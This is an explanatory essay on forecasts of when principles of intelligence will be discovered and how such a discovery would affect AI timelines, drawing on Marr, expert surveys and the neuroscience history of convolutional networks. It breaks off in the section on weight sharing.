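# Forecasts of when the principles of intelligence will be understood, and what they mean for the pace of AI

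## What a principle of intelligence would be, and how finding one could affect AI

Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted that studying brains and minds would reveal general principles of intelligence, and that artificial intelligence (AI) would advance by using them. This hope is about as old as AI research. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell built the Logic Theorist, arguably the first AI program, after thinking about how human mathematicians develop proofs. They presented it in 1956 at a meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that many people regard as the birth of cognitive science, the study of the mind as a system that processes information. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths recounts this history in AI Impacts' interview notes, *Conversation with Tom Griffiths*.

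Some forecasters have predicted the year when the principles of intelligence will be discovered. Others think AI doesn't need them. The disagreement matters for predicting how fast AI will progress. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, requires a breakthrough in the science of the mind, its date depends on that science; otherwise, a forecast about neuroscience is a poor guide to the future of AI.

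For these forecasts, a principle of intelligence is a general, compact account of how a system learns or reasons that holds for both brains and machines and could guide the design of either.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a vision researcher at MIT, described what an explanation of intelligence would have to include. In his book *Vision* (1982), he argued that understanding a machine that processes information requires explaining it at three levels: the problem it solves and why, the representation and algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that run the algorithm. He used a supermarket cash register as an example.

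What the register does is add. Marr also wanted to know why it adds prices and does not, say, multiply them, and he found the reason in what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which the goods reach the cashier should make no difference, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each pile separately. Anyone who buys an item and returns it for a refund should end up having spent nothing. Mathematicians know these conditions as the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and Marr calls it a theorem that they define addition. (As bare algebra they also fit clock arithmetic, in which 9 and 4 make 1, so a strict proof needs a condition more than he lists.)

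The way the register writes its numbers first matters at the second level, where a designer might choose Arabic numerals and the method children learn at school, which adds the least significant digits first and carries when the sum exceeds 9. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 and hard to see whether it is a power of 2, while binary notation does the reverse. The third level is the hardware, which for the register means wires and transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm on different hardware, and Marr mentions two researchers who used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a machine that never loses at tic-tac-toe.

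The levels constrain one another only loosely, so brains and machines could share a principle even though their hardware has little in common. A conventional computer has roughly as many connections as logic gates, while a brain, by Marr's figure, has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells. A principle that holds for both must therefore concern the problem or the algorithm. So a complete map of somebody's neurons would not by itself be a principle in this sense, although a researcher might use it to find one.

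### Candidate principles, and the possibility that there are none

Griffiths (2017), in *Aerodynamics For Cognition*, offers some modest candidate principles. One group concerns inductive bias, the assumptions a learner makes before seeing any data, which determine how it generalises from few examples. When people judge whether A causes B, they assume that a cause makes its effect more likely and that it works nearly every time. The methods taught in statistics courses usually assume neither and test for any dependence between A and B. People's two assumptions let them reach a conclusion from only a few cases.

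The other group concerns the best use of limited computation. The full calculation of how well an action will turn out on average multiplies the value *u* of every possible outcome by its probability *p* and adds up the products, Σ *p·u*. A mind that has time to consider only a few outcomes must take a sample. Griffiths argues that its estimate will be less noisy if it picks outcomes by how much they matter as well as by how likely they are, so disasters come to mind more often than they happen. People do overestimate the risk of plane crashes and shark attacks. On Griffiths's account, this is a by-product of a sensible strategy, although psychologists have long considered it irrational. The same reasoning applies to any machine with limited computation. Griffiths starts from the problem, derives a good solution and then compares it with what people do, much as Marr recommended.

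Other proposals are far more ambitious. *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence* (2022) proposes two principles for intelligence in general: roughly, that a learner should describe what it observes as compactly as possible, and that it should be able to reproduce its observations from the description. The paper also sets a useful standard for what makes a principle of intelligence scientific rather than a philosophical guideline. The principle has to rest on quantities measurable from a finite number of observations and lead to systems that run on limited resources. Many ideas that people have called principles of the brain would not meet this standard.

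The idea that intelligence as a whole has principles of this kind is still a guess. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) call it a "fascinating hypothesis" that a few principles could explain human and animal intelligence. They contrast this with the possibility that explaining it would require an encyclopedic list of heuristics.

Marr (1977) took that possibility seriously decades earlier. He reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that many of his colleagues expected to find at least one important principle, and probably several, underlying intelligence. But he distinguished problems that have a clean theory (Type 1) from problems that many processes solve together by interacting in ways nobody can describe more simply (Type 2). His example of Type 2 was protein folding. At each moment only a few of the forces on the chain matter, but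 they matter decisively, and a simplified theory that leaves most of them out will fail. He suspected that the grammar of natural language might be similar.

Marr saw that nobody can be sure which type a problem belongs to. Failing to find a compact theory does not show that there is none, and a large program may solve the problem but hide the theory among the many small decisions that went into writing it. Marr remarked of a program without a theory that "its only possible virtue might be that it works".

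### Neural networks, backpropagation and scaling

The most prominent AI systems today work, although their builders did not begin with a theory of what intelligence is. These systems are artificial neural networks, which *Brains And Other Thinking Machines* (Griffiths, 2015) describes as large systems of simple elements that interact in complex ways. Each element, or unit, receives some numbers, multiplies each by the strength of the connection it came through, and adds up the results. It then applies a fixed function to the sum and sends the output to the next units. A "deep" network has many layers of units. The units bear a slight resemblance to nerve cells. In the lecture *Building Machines that Learn and Think Like People*, the Harvard psychologist Gershman (2017) compares a unit's inputs and output to the signals that a neuron collects and sends on, but adds that any biologist can list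 many differences.

A network learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections, and the standard way to do this is backpropagation. The program runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, and works backwards through the layers to compute how much each connection contributed to it. In an invented example, a network has a single connection of strength 0.5, so an input of 2 gives an output of 1, but the right answer is 3. The error, measured as the square of the difference, is 4, and calculus gives its slope with respect to the strength as 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that a stronger connection would reduce the error. A small step of 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 raises the strength to 0.9 and the output to 1.8, and the error falls to 1.44. In a real network, the program does this for all the connections at once and repeats it over a huge number of examples.

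Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power, more data and larger models, with no new theory of intelligence. Developers can keep the training method much the same, and they can write it down in full. But they generally cannot write down the algorithm that the trained network ends up running, or explain why it suits the problem. In Marr's terms, they have the hardware and a method for producing the middle level, the algorithm, but they are missing most of the top level. A trained network therefore looks a good deal like one of his Type 2 solutions, and it raises the same doubt about whether there is a clean theory inside or nothing simpler to find.

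### The argument from flight

Both sides in the dispute over brain research appeal to the aeroplane, an earlier case of engineers outdoing nature. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use it in their influential AI textbook. In the version Gershman quotes, they argue that inventors such as the Wright brothers managed to fly only after they stopped trying to copy birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. They add that no aeronautics textbook sets the goal of building a machine that could fool pigeons into thinking it is a pigeon.

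In the textbook, the remark is directed only at the Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's. Russell and Norvig say that AI researchers have put little effort into passing the test because they think it more important to study the underlying principles of intelligence. They argue that AI should look for something like aerodynamics instead of imitating people, though AI researchers often cite the remark as a reason to ignore the brain. Marr had already made nearly the same point about neuroscience. He wrote in *Vision* that studying perception by looking only at neurons is like studying bird flight by looking only at feathers. The shapes of feathers and wings make sense once one knows aerodynamics.

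Griffiths gave his answer in the interview, which AI Impacts (2016), a group that researches the future of AI, published in September of that year. He addressed "critics" in general and did not name Russell and Norvig. He granted that a jet works very differently from a bird, but said both have to contend with aerodynamics, so they can be seen as two solutions to the same physical problem. He said he did not know which aspect of human intelligence has most to offer AI. It could be the power of neurons as computing units, or the efficiency of particular strategies of thought. He guessed that it was abstract computational problems and their ideal solutions, which is Marr's top level, and he expected to find the equivalent of aerodynamics for intelligent systems there. A year later he argued more directly for studying people, saying that engineers can learn about aerodynamics from birds' wings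 and then apply it to a jet. He has continued this work since, and discussed his book on the mathematics of thought in Super Data Science Podcast's *The Laws of Thought* (2026).

The history of flight gives him some support. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal wanted to build a glider that could carry a man, so he needed to know how lift and drag change with a wing's dimensions. According to *The Stepping Stones of Flight* (2020), he realised that the shape of the wing's cross-section was crucial, and he began by studying the wings of birds, especially storks. He then built replicas and measured their lift in his laboratory, in experiments that took nearly twenty years. Lilienthal both copied birds and measured lift, so Russell and Norvig's version draws too sharp a break between imitation and measurement.

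The two camps are closer than their slogans make them seem. Griffiths even takes his standard for the good use of limited computation from Russell, whom he calls a colleague. People do disagree about whether brains and minds are a good place to look for the theory, or whether engineers will learn it faster from experiments on their own machines. Gershman gives two reasons for studying people: the human brain is the only proof we have that an intelligent computing device can exist, and people could still do many things computers could not. Each task that machines master weakens the second reason but not the first, though the first doesn't show what to copy.

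Neither version of the analogy shows that intelligence has general principles, as flight has aerodynamics. The same physical laws govern the air around a stork and a jet, but it is uncertain whether learning a language, recognising a face and planning a journey have that much in common.

### How a discovery could change the pace of AI

Suppose that such a principle exists and somebody finds it. The effect on AI depends on what engineers could have done without it.

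Building AGI might require knowing the principle. Marr came close to this view in 1977, when he wrote that one has to know exactly what algorithms are supposed to do before one can devise them. If that holds for general intelligence, scaling will stall short of AGI until researchers find the principle. But Marr also held that programs can solve some problems that have no compact theory, and general intelligence could be one of them.

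Engineers who understood the principle might be able to design a system that needs less data or computing power, while others kept enlarging existing models. Goyal and Bengio write that if their hypothesis is right, people could more easily build intelligent machines. They do not claim that the principle would be enough. A physicist who knows the laws of nature may still need a great deal of computation to predict a complex system, and they expect the same to be true of brains.

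The explanation could also arrive after the machines. The textbook chapter *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* points out that people who built flying machines to test their ideas ended up with both aeroplanes and a better understanding of aerodynamics. Tomaso Poggio, who developed the idea of levels with Marr, has used electricity as the comparison instead. If the machines come first, a principle might still improve later ones, but the date of its discovery would not affect when the first AGI appears.

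A 2021 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, shows why these cases are so hard to tell apart in advance. He wrote it as a dialogue with an imagined Hans Moravec, the roboticist who in 1988 projected human-level AI for around 2010. Moravec had estimated from the workings of the retina that a brain performs some 10 trillion operations per second, and had used a graph to predict when supercomputers would match it. He was almost exactly right about the supercomputers, which by Yudkowsky's reckoning reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

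Yudkowsky's diagnosis is that the date depends on three things, and that Moravec had a graph for only one of them. Call the computing power available in year *t* *C(t)*, and the state of knowledge about cognition and algorithms *K(t)*. The third is a function *R*, the computing power that AGI requires at a given level of knowledge. AGI becomes possible in the first year in which

*C(t)* ≥ *R(K(t))*.

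We can extrapolate *C* from past hardware. Knowledge also grows, but nobody has a good measure of it. We know almost nothing about *R*, except that it should fall as knowledge rises.

Researchers at the funder Open Philanthropy had tried to fill this gap in 2020 by assuming that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a task every two or three years. Yudkowsky objected that such a steady rate seems to imply, absurdly, that the methods of 2006 could have matched any AI feat of 2021 with about fifty times the computing power. The Open Philanthropy character in his dialogue denies that the model implies this, and the two do not resolve the disagreement. His objection is strong if a new idea makes feasible what no realistic amount of computing would have achieved before, and weaker if progress consists mostly of many small savings in computation.

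The same argument counts against anyone who puts a date on a principle of intelligence, because that is a forecast of *K*, which has no trend to extrapolate. Turning that date into a forecast about AI also requires estimating how far the principle would lower *R*. If the principle is a requirement, no amount of computing is enough until somebody finds it. If it opens a second route to AI, it lowers an *R* that computing power might have reached anyway. If the explanation comes late, computing power reaches *R* before the explanation is found.

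### A worked example

Some invented numbers help show how much this matters. Suppose scaling has a 50% chance of delivering what it can by 2035, and a principle of intelligence has a 10% chance of being found and applied by then. Suppose also that success in one doesn't change the chance of success in the other.

If AGI needs both, its chance is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. If either is enough, AGI fails to arrive only when both fail. The probability of that is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, so the chance of AGI is 55%. Two people can therefore agree on every forecast about science and engineering and still differ by a factor of eleven about AGI. The last column shows what happens if new results in neuroscience persuade both people to double their estimates of the chance of finding the principle.

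| What AGI needs | Chance by 2035, principle at 10% | Chance by 2035, principle at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both scaling and the principle | 5% | 10% |
| Either one | 55% | 60% |
| Scaling only; the explanation comes later | 50% | 50% |

The good news from neuroscience doubles the probability someone assigns to AGI if they think AGI requires the principle, and adds five percentage points if they think there are two routes to AGI.

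The assumption of independence is probably false, because powerful AI could help scientists find the principle. If the principle were found only in futures where scaling had also succeeded, the chance of AGI would be 10% if AGI needs both and 50% if either suffices. If it were found only where scaling had failed, the figures would be 0% and 60%. The gap between the two views remains wide in every case. The 50% also means something slightly different under each view. If AGI needs both, it is the chance that scaling supplies everything except the principle, whereas if either suffices, it is the chance that scaling produces AGI on its own.

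### Three questions for any forecast

A forecast that the study of the brain will transform AI by a certain year combines several claims, and some can be wrong even if others are right. Readers can assess such a forecast by asking whether anyone found the predicted principle by the given date, whether it improved AI, and whether AI progress had to wait for it.

Answering the first question requires knowing which of Marr's levels the forecaster meant. Researchers could finish a map of the brain on schedule and still be unable to explain what the brain computes or why.

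The second question is about transfer, which means using an idea from research on brains or minds in an AI system. It is easy to give such research too much credit. Gershman observes that many computer scientists say biology inspired them when they mean only that their networks look vaguely like biological ones. Reaching "human level" is not good evidence of transfer either, because a system may match people on some measure while computing and learning in quite different ways. A convincing case of transfer needs a traceable path from a finding about brains or minds to a design that works better because of it.

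The third question is the hardest because it is about what engineers would have achieved without the principle. Missed forecasts can help answer it. If the forecast year passes without anyone finding a principle, and AI has gained the abilities in question anyway, those abilities did not require it. If AI has stalled too, the reason is less clear, because engineers may have needed the principle or just bigger computers.

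## What AI researchers and neuroscientists have answered when asked

Surveys have asked AI researchers for dates since at least 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would reach adult human-level intelligence and when brain studies would contribute to machine intelligence. The Edinburgh AI researcher Michie (1973) plotted both sets of answers on a small graph in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* but did not discuss the second. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that respondents were roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years for human-level machines. The 20-year estimate had proved wrong by 1992. Michie thought the field's goal was a systematic theory of intelligent processes wherever they occur. He too compared it to aerodynamics, which he said most people associate with aeroplanes and not with birds.

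### The AI@50 poll

In July 2006, Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference held fifty years after the summer workshop there that launched AI as a field. Over three days, participants answered 39 multiple-choice questions using a wireless voting device. The best-known result is that 41% thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* gives both figures, with a warning that the number of voters is unknown.

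The number is now known because the philosopher Vincent Müller, who had attended the conference, later obtained the unpublished results from its organisers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) prints three questions from the first day with their vote counts, and two of them are about the brain. One was when, at the earliest, we would understand the brain's basic operations, or "mental steps", well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. The other was the same question about the brain's architecture, meaning how its control is organised.

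| Earliest date | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence (123 votes) | We understand the brain's basic operations well enough (89 votes) | We understand the brain's architecture well enough (110 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years (by 2016) | 5% | 18% | 11% |
| In 11 to 25 years (by 2031) | 2% | 10% | 14% |
| In 26 to 50 years (by 2056) | 11% | 21% | 22% |
| Later | 41% | 29% | 40% |
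| Never | 41% | 21% | 14% |

Nearly half the voters expected the necessary understanding of the brain by 2056, but fewer than one in five expected the machine by then. These views are compatible, because people could know how to build the machine before they finish it, and the question about the brain mentioned only "thought", which is narrower than the "every aspect of human intelligence" required of the machine. The poll is well known for its pessimism, which is mostly about the machine.

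Some of the difference could come from sceptics who skipped the brain questions. That could explain the whole drop in "never" on the operations question, which 34 fewer people answered, but not on the architecture question. If the 110 people who answered that one were all among the 123, and the other 13 would all have voted "never", the share would still have been only 23%.

We know much less about who the voters were. The conference brought together surviving participants of the 1956 workshop, graduate students funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, and a few theoreticians. According to the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, whom AI Impacts cites, many respondents were probably students, and some may have taken the question about machines to include consciousness. A voter who read it that way and doubted that a computer could ever be conscious would have chosen "never", whatever they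 thought about the progress of AI.

Speakers at the conference disagreed as well. John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 workshop, told the journalist Bradbury (2006), in *It's a no-brainer*, that humans are "not very good right now at understanding intelligence". The neuroscientist Sejnowski (2007), in *A Breakthrough In Understanding Intelligence Is Around The Corner*, was more hopeful. He pointed out that dopamine neurons respond much like a learning algorithm that had taught a computer to play backgammon at championship level. But he said only that the breakthrough would come "before too long", which is too vague to be proved wrong.

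### Müller and Bostrom's ranking of approaches

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled 549 people, of whom 170 (31%) replied. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents first selected any number of research approaches that might contribute the most to it, then estimated when it would arrive. The table shows eight of the 17 options.

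| Approach | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (systems that combine abilities such as memory, planning and learning) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that computational neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods completely unknown at the time | 32.5% |
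| Whole brain emulation (a simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as it would) | 29.0% |

The leading percentages are consistent with a total of 169 replies, which would mean 81 respondents ticked cognitive science, 71 the algorithms of computational neuroscience, 67 neural networks and 60 datasets. These gaps are too small to give the order within the list much weight, but the poll does show that respondents rated the study of minds and brains at least as highly as the ingredients of scaling.

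Progress since then has come mainly from approaches further down the table. In its report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) attributes large language models to leaps in computing power and to the mass of human data collected through the internet. These models are neural networks. An investor who followed the 2013 ranking would have put cognitive science ahead of neural networks, data and computing power.

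The respondents were not necessarily wrong. They were judging what would contribute to a machine that can do most professions, and nobody can score their ranking until people agree that such a machine exists. Respondents could tick both cognitive science and neural networks without saying how much each would contribute, so ticking cognitive science did not mean they doubted neural networks. The labels also overlap. Neural networks owe at least their name and rough outline to nerve cells, so a respondent could have regarded their success as a success for neuroscience. And the comparison doesn't show what would have happened if companies had spent as much on cognitive science as they did on computing.

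The results also depend on who replied. Of the 170 replies, 107 came from computer scientists, 20 from philosophers, 14 from psychologists and cognitive scientists, and 3 from biologists and neuroscientists, so the enthusiasm for computational neuroscience came almost entirely from outside biology. About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. The largest group, with 72 replies, had attended meetings in Oxford on artificial general intelligence, which only a small minority of AI researchers then pursued directly. In this group, 46% ticked whole brain emulation, while none of the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers did. The groups did not differ significantly on the other approaches.

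Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. They had wondered, for example, whether people who thought AI needs a body would expect it later. People who believed AI would draw on the science of the mind evidently did not expect a longer wait for it either. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040.

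Some respondents explained their answers in comments, which are collected in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. Argyris Dentsoras, who applies AI to engineering design, thought progress inevitably depends on how good our models of human cognition and the brain are. Another respondent saw two routes, reverse engineering the brain and inventing something new, and recommended trying both because it was unclear which would work. A third complained that the list included neural networks but not machine learning in general.

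Benjamin Kuipers said that a deeper understanding of a problem can reveal how hard it is, a possibility that forecasts of a breakthrough tend to miss. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert's hope of mechanising mathematics looked plausible, but by 1935 it did not, because Kurt Gödel had proved a theorem about the limits of formal systems. Kuipers did not think Gödel's theorem itself stands in the way of AI. But if researchers do find a principle of intelligence, it may show that some part of the task needs more computation than anyone had hoped.

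### Steve Potter on borrowing from the brain piece by piece

Steve Potter, a neuroengineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has connected living rat neurons to robots. One robot used its arms to draw on paper, but its drawings never improved past a toddler's scribbles. His views come from AI Impacts' *Conversation with Steve Potter* (2015), notes on his interview with the researcher Katja Grace.

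Potter found it hard to think of cases in which neuroscience had helped AI with its higher-level ideas, but he offered two partial ones. In the first, the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robotic legs that respond directly to what they sense and send one another messages to coordinate their movement. Potter thought this idea could have come from neuroscience, but he wasn't sure, and Brooks may have had it on his own. The second was neuromorphic engineering, the design of chips that signal in tiny pulses as nerve cells do, which has been applied in cameras that mimic the signals between retina and brain. Only the second can be traced from a finding to a design, and it leads to a better sensor but has little to do with how a system learns or reasons.

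Potter was more optimistic about the future, because the brain does well where the AI of 2015 did badly, such as acting in the real world in real time. He suggested studying how a bee, or a human driver, handles the situations a self-driving car must deal with. He also gave the example of memory search. He can meet someone and be sure at once that he has never seen them before, and nobody yet knows how the brain does this.

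Potter expected AI researchers to apply pieces of neuroscience as they went, rather than wait for a finished theory of the brain. If he is right, they can keep borrowing from neuroscience for decades without anyone finding a general principle, and the date on which somebody "understands the brain" will be a poor guide to progress in AI.

He also said that it would take over a hundred years to develop a robot butler that could convince you it was human, and that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's dates were far too early. A butler needs a lifelike body as well as a mind, so this forecast doesn't cover a program that only reads and writes. In hindsight, Potter was too cautious about neural networks. He said they were slow to be turned into useful products, but they have since become the basis of the most prominent AI systems.

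### Twelve answers on whether we will ever understand the brain

The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, collected answers from 12 people it calls leading neuroscientists in *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025). One is a law professor and another works at the AI company DeepMind. They also considered how we would know we had succeeded and how long it might take, but none of them gave a year.

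The Centre classified three of the answers as "never" and two as "not in our lifetime". Most of the other respondents thought a complete understanding unlikely or impossible, or questioned what "understanding" means. Botond Roska thinks researchers may one day know what neural circuits do cell by cell, but would then have to study each cell, gene and protein, and how they all interact. Mark Walton doubts that neuroscience will explain much about how great novels and films are created.

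Understanding the principles of intelligence requires much less than a complete understanding of the brain. Pieter Goltstein thinks we will never understand every detail of the brain at every level, but he is confident that we can understand basic principles and relations. Peter Dayan puts the chance of a complete understanding at essentially zero, but he would be satisfied with a coarse model that answers most of his questions. He hopes that in the medium term we will understand enough to help psychiatry. Roska's list of what would remain to be understood is mostly about what Marr called the hardware level. The answers under "never" are therefore weak evidence against a compact theory of learning or reasoning.

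The answers make it hard to call 16 of the 89 votes in the 2006 AI@50 poll correct. Those voters said that by 2016 we would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate thought, and five of them believed we already did. Nineteen years after the poll, Megha Sehgal said that neuroscientists barely understand how a single neuron computes, and Arjun Bharioke said that they have no general rules for guessing what a given circuit of neurons might do.

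The respondents disagreed about whether building a brain would count as understanding it. Bharioke would not be satisfied with a replica and wants to be able to predict what a circuit will do. Ehud Ahissar quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that he did not understand what he could not create, because building something shows at once which theories cannot work. Dileep George of DeepMind thinks understanding the brain will involve building systems that generalise as flexibly as people do and learn from as little data, then mapping those systems onto the brain's circuits. He thinks current AI is far from this. By his definition, the brain cannot be fully understood before human-like AI exists, so building such AI cannot depend on a full understanding, though it might still require partial insights.

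Ahissar also rejects Marr's approach. He finds it misleading to treat brains as machines that solve known problems, because they evolved while managing to survive and nobody gave them a task. This is a serious challenge to anyone who begins by asking what the brain computes, and it is strongest for abilities that have no obvious standard of success. Flight does have one, so aerodynamics can explain the shape of birds' wings even though nobody gave birds the task of flying.

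### The AAAI survey and the need for new ideas

A panel of 24 researchers produced the AAAI report between summer 2024 and spring 2025 under Francesca Rossi, then the association's president, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The panel also surveyed the wider community. Of the 475 people who responded, two thirds were in universities and about a fifth were students.

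The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches will produce AGI. The headline mentions only language models, but the question covered current approaches of every kind. It is also unclear what counts as "current". The AAAI report treats "large reasoning models" as research still under way, so one respondent could have counted them as a current approach and another as the kind of new idea needed beyond scaling.

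The survey also covered symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic instead of the learned connections of a neural network. Of those who answered a question about the minimum share of symbolic techniques needed for human-level reasoning, 61.8% said at least half. Only about 55% of the sample took the questions on reasoning, so the 61.8% represents roughly 160 people, or a third of all respondents. They may also have disagreed about what counts as half of a set of techniques.

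Both results suggest that many AI researchers think something is missing, but neither implies that it will come from brain research. Symbolic AI has roots in the study of the mind, since the Logic Theorist grew out of thinking about how mathematicians work. But the AAAI panel values formal reasoning largely because it guarantees correct conclusions, which people find hard to guarantee themselves. So researchers who want more logic in AI may want it for tasks where human thought is a poor model. The panel's report has 17 chapters, including one on cognitive science but none on neuroscience.

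### How wording and the choice of respondents shape the answers

For its June 2017 issue, IEEE Spectrum asked a group of prominent technologists when we will have computers as capable as the brain. The answers, published in *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), range from "soon" to four centuries, and much of that spread comes from differences in what people took "capable" to mean. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who said "soon", was thinking of raw computing power, which he estimated gets ten times cheaper every five years. The psychologist Gary Marcus chose the ability to read, and to reason about new situations, as fluently as people do. He thought this would take 20 to 50 years and expected it to need techniques fairly different from those of the time. Brooks changed the question to when machines would be recognisably as intelligent and as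 conscious as humans, and answered that it would take well over 100 years.

Robin Hanson, who has written a book about a future of emulated brains, expected such computers within a century or so if people manage to emulate brains, and in two to four centuries if they don't. His answer is unusual in showing how much difference he thought emulation would make.

Forecasts can vary as much with respondents' location as with a question's wording. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports AI researchers' estimates of when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's. Overall, respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years, but the figure was 30 years for those from Asia and 74 for those from North America. In the AAAI survey, 53% of respondents were in North America and 20% in Asia.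 If the same regional gap still existed in 2025, reversing those proportions might have produced a more optimistic report.

Opinions also change quickly. When Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, the forecast date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in their 2022 survey. The AAAI respondents were also judging the systems that existed when they were surveyed.

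Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, faulted nearly every earlier poll because most of the respondents were not AI scientists, or they were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or the pollsters had no objective rule for choosing them, as at AI@50. He made an exception only for the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll, who gave a median of 2050 for a 50% chance, but only 29 of them had replied. He also suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems unrealistic and later seems overconfident. He listed a neuroscience breakthrough that reveals the brain's algorithms for general intelligence among the events that could upset all these forecasts, but respondents rarely say whether their dates allow for one.

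Refusals also distort the results. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, would not answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire because he considered it biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the majority who had not replied expected later dates, but three answers were far too few to rule it out.

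Few people work on both AI and neuroscience. Müller and Bostrom heard from three biologists or neuroscientists, while the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre asked its respondents about the brain but not about AI. Potter guessed that about 20 of the roughly 30,000 people who attend the Society for Neuroscience's meeting want to create human-level AI.

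## Two claimed successes: convolutional networks and reinforcement learning

Researchers who expect neuroscience to advance AI usually argue that it has done so before. Hassabis (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, called neuroscience a rich source of inspiration for new algorithms. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, went further and called it an essential driver of progress in AI. The 27 researchers who signed that paper, published in *Nature Communications* in 2023, call for large investments in NeuroAI, research that joins neuroscience and AI in the hope of advancing both. Their main historical examples are convolutional networks, which recognise images, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward and punishment which actions to take.

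In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) examined the same two examples and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but ideas mostly went from AI to neuroscience.

### From a cat's brain to a cheque reader

In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They showed the cats light and dark spots and listened to the cells over a loudspeaker, but heard nothing. *The life of the cortical column* quotes Hubel's recollection that, after several hours on one cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the projector and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell had responded to the edge of the slide moving across the cat's retina, not to the dot.

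Hubel and Wiesel then distinguished two types of cell. A simple cell responds to light in one small part of the visual field and is suppressed by light just beside it, so it detects a bar or an edge in one place. A complex cell responds to similar patterns, even when they shift slightly in position. They proposed a hierarchy in which simple cells feed complex cells, which feed cells that respond to more complicated patterns.

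Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, simulated this hierarchy on a computer. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, explained that he wanted to understand how brains recognise patterns. He doubted that physiological experiments alone could reveal this and hoped a working model would give a clue. His network alternates layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells", which correspond roughly to Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells. The S-cells in a layer form several planes, and each plane detects one feature, such as a line at a certain angle, everywhere in the image. A C-cell responds if at least one S-cell in its patch of a plane responds strongly.

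A row of six pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright, shows why this helps. Five detectors each subtract a pixel from its neighbour on the right. The row 0 0 0 1 1 1 produces 0 0 1 0 0, where the 1 marks the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the row becomes 0 0 1 1 1 1 and the detectors produce 0 1 0 0 0. A C-cell that takes the largest of the five outputs gives 1 in both cases, so it detects the edge wherever it is. Fukushima stacked several such pairs of layers, each covering more of the image than the one before, until a single cell in the last layer responded to one shape anywhere in the picture.

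His network learned from unlabeled patterns. Each pattern strengthened the connections of the S-cells that responded to it most strongly. Every other cell in the same plane received the same change, so the detectors in a plane stayed identical.

Yann LeCun's group at AT&T used a similar layout but trained it with backpropagation. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun 1989) describes a network that takes a 16-by-16-pixel image and has ten output units, one for each digit. Training adjusted every connection to push the correct unit towards +1 and the other nine towards −1. In an earlier version, the researchers had chosen the connections of the first few layers by hand. The group tested the approach on handwritten postcodes from the US Postal Service, and LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) later reported a commercial system that read several million cheques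 a day. As computers became faster and image collections larger, convolutional networks came to dominate computer vision.

### Weight sharing

"Convolution" means applying the same small filter at every position in an image. A filter of 5 × 5 pixels has 25 weights, the connection strengths that the network learns. It fits into an image of 32 × 32 pixels at 28 × 28 = 784 positions. If every position had its own weights, the network would have to learn 784 × 25 = 19,600 of them to detect one feature. Sharing the same weights across all positions reduces that number to 25.

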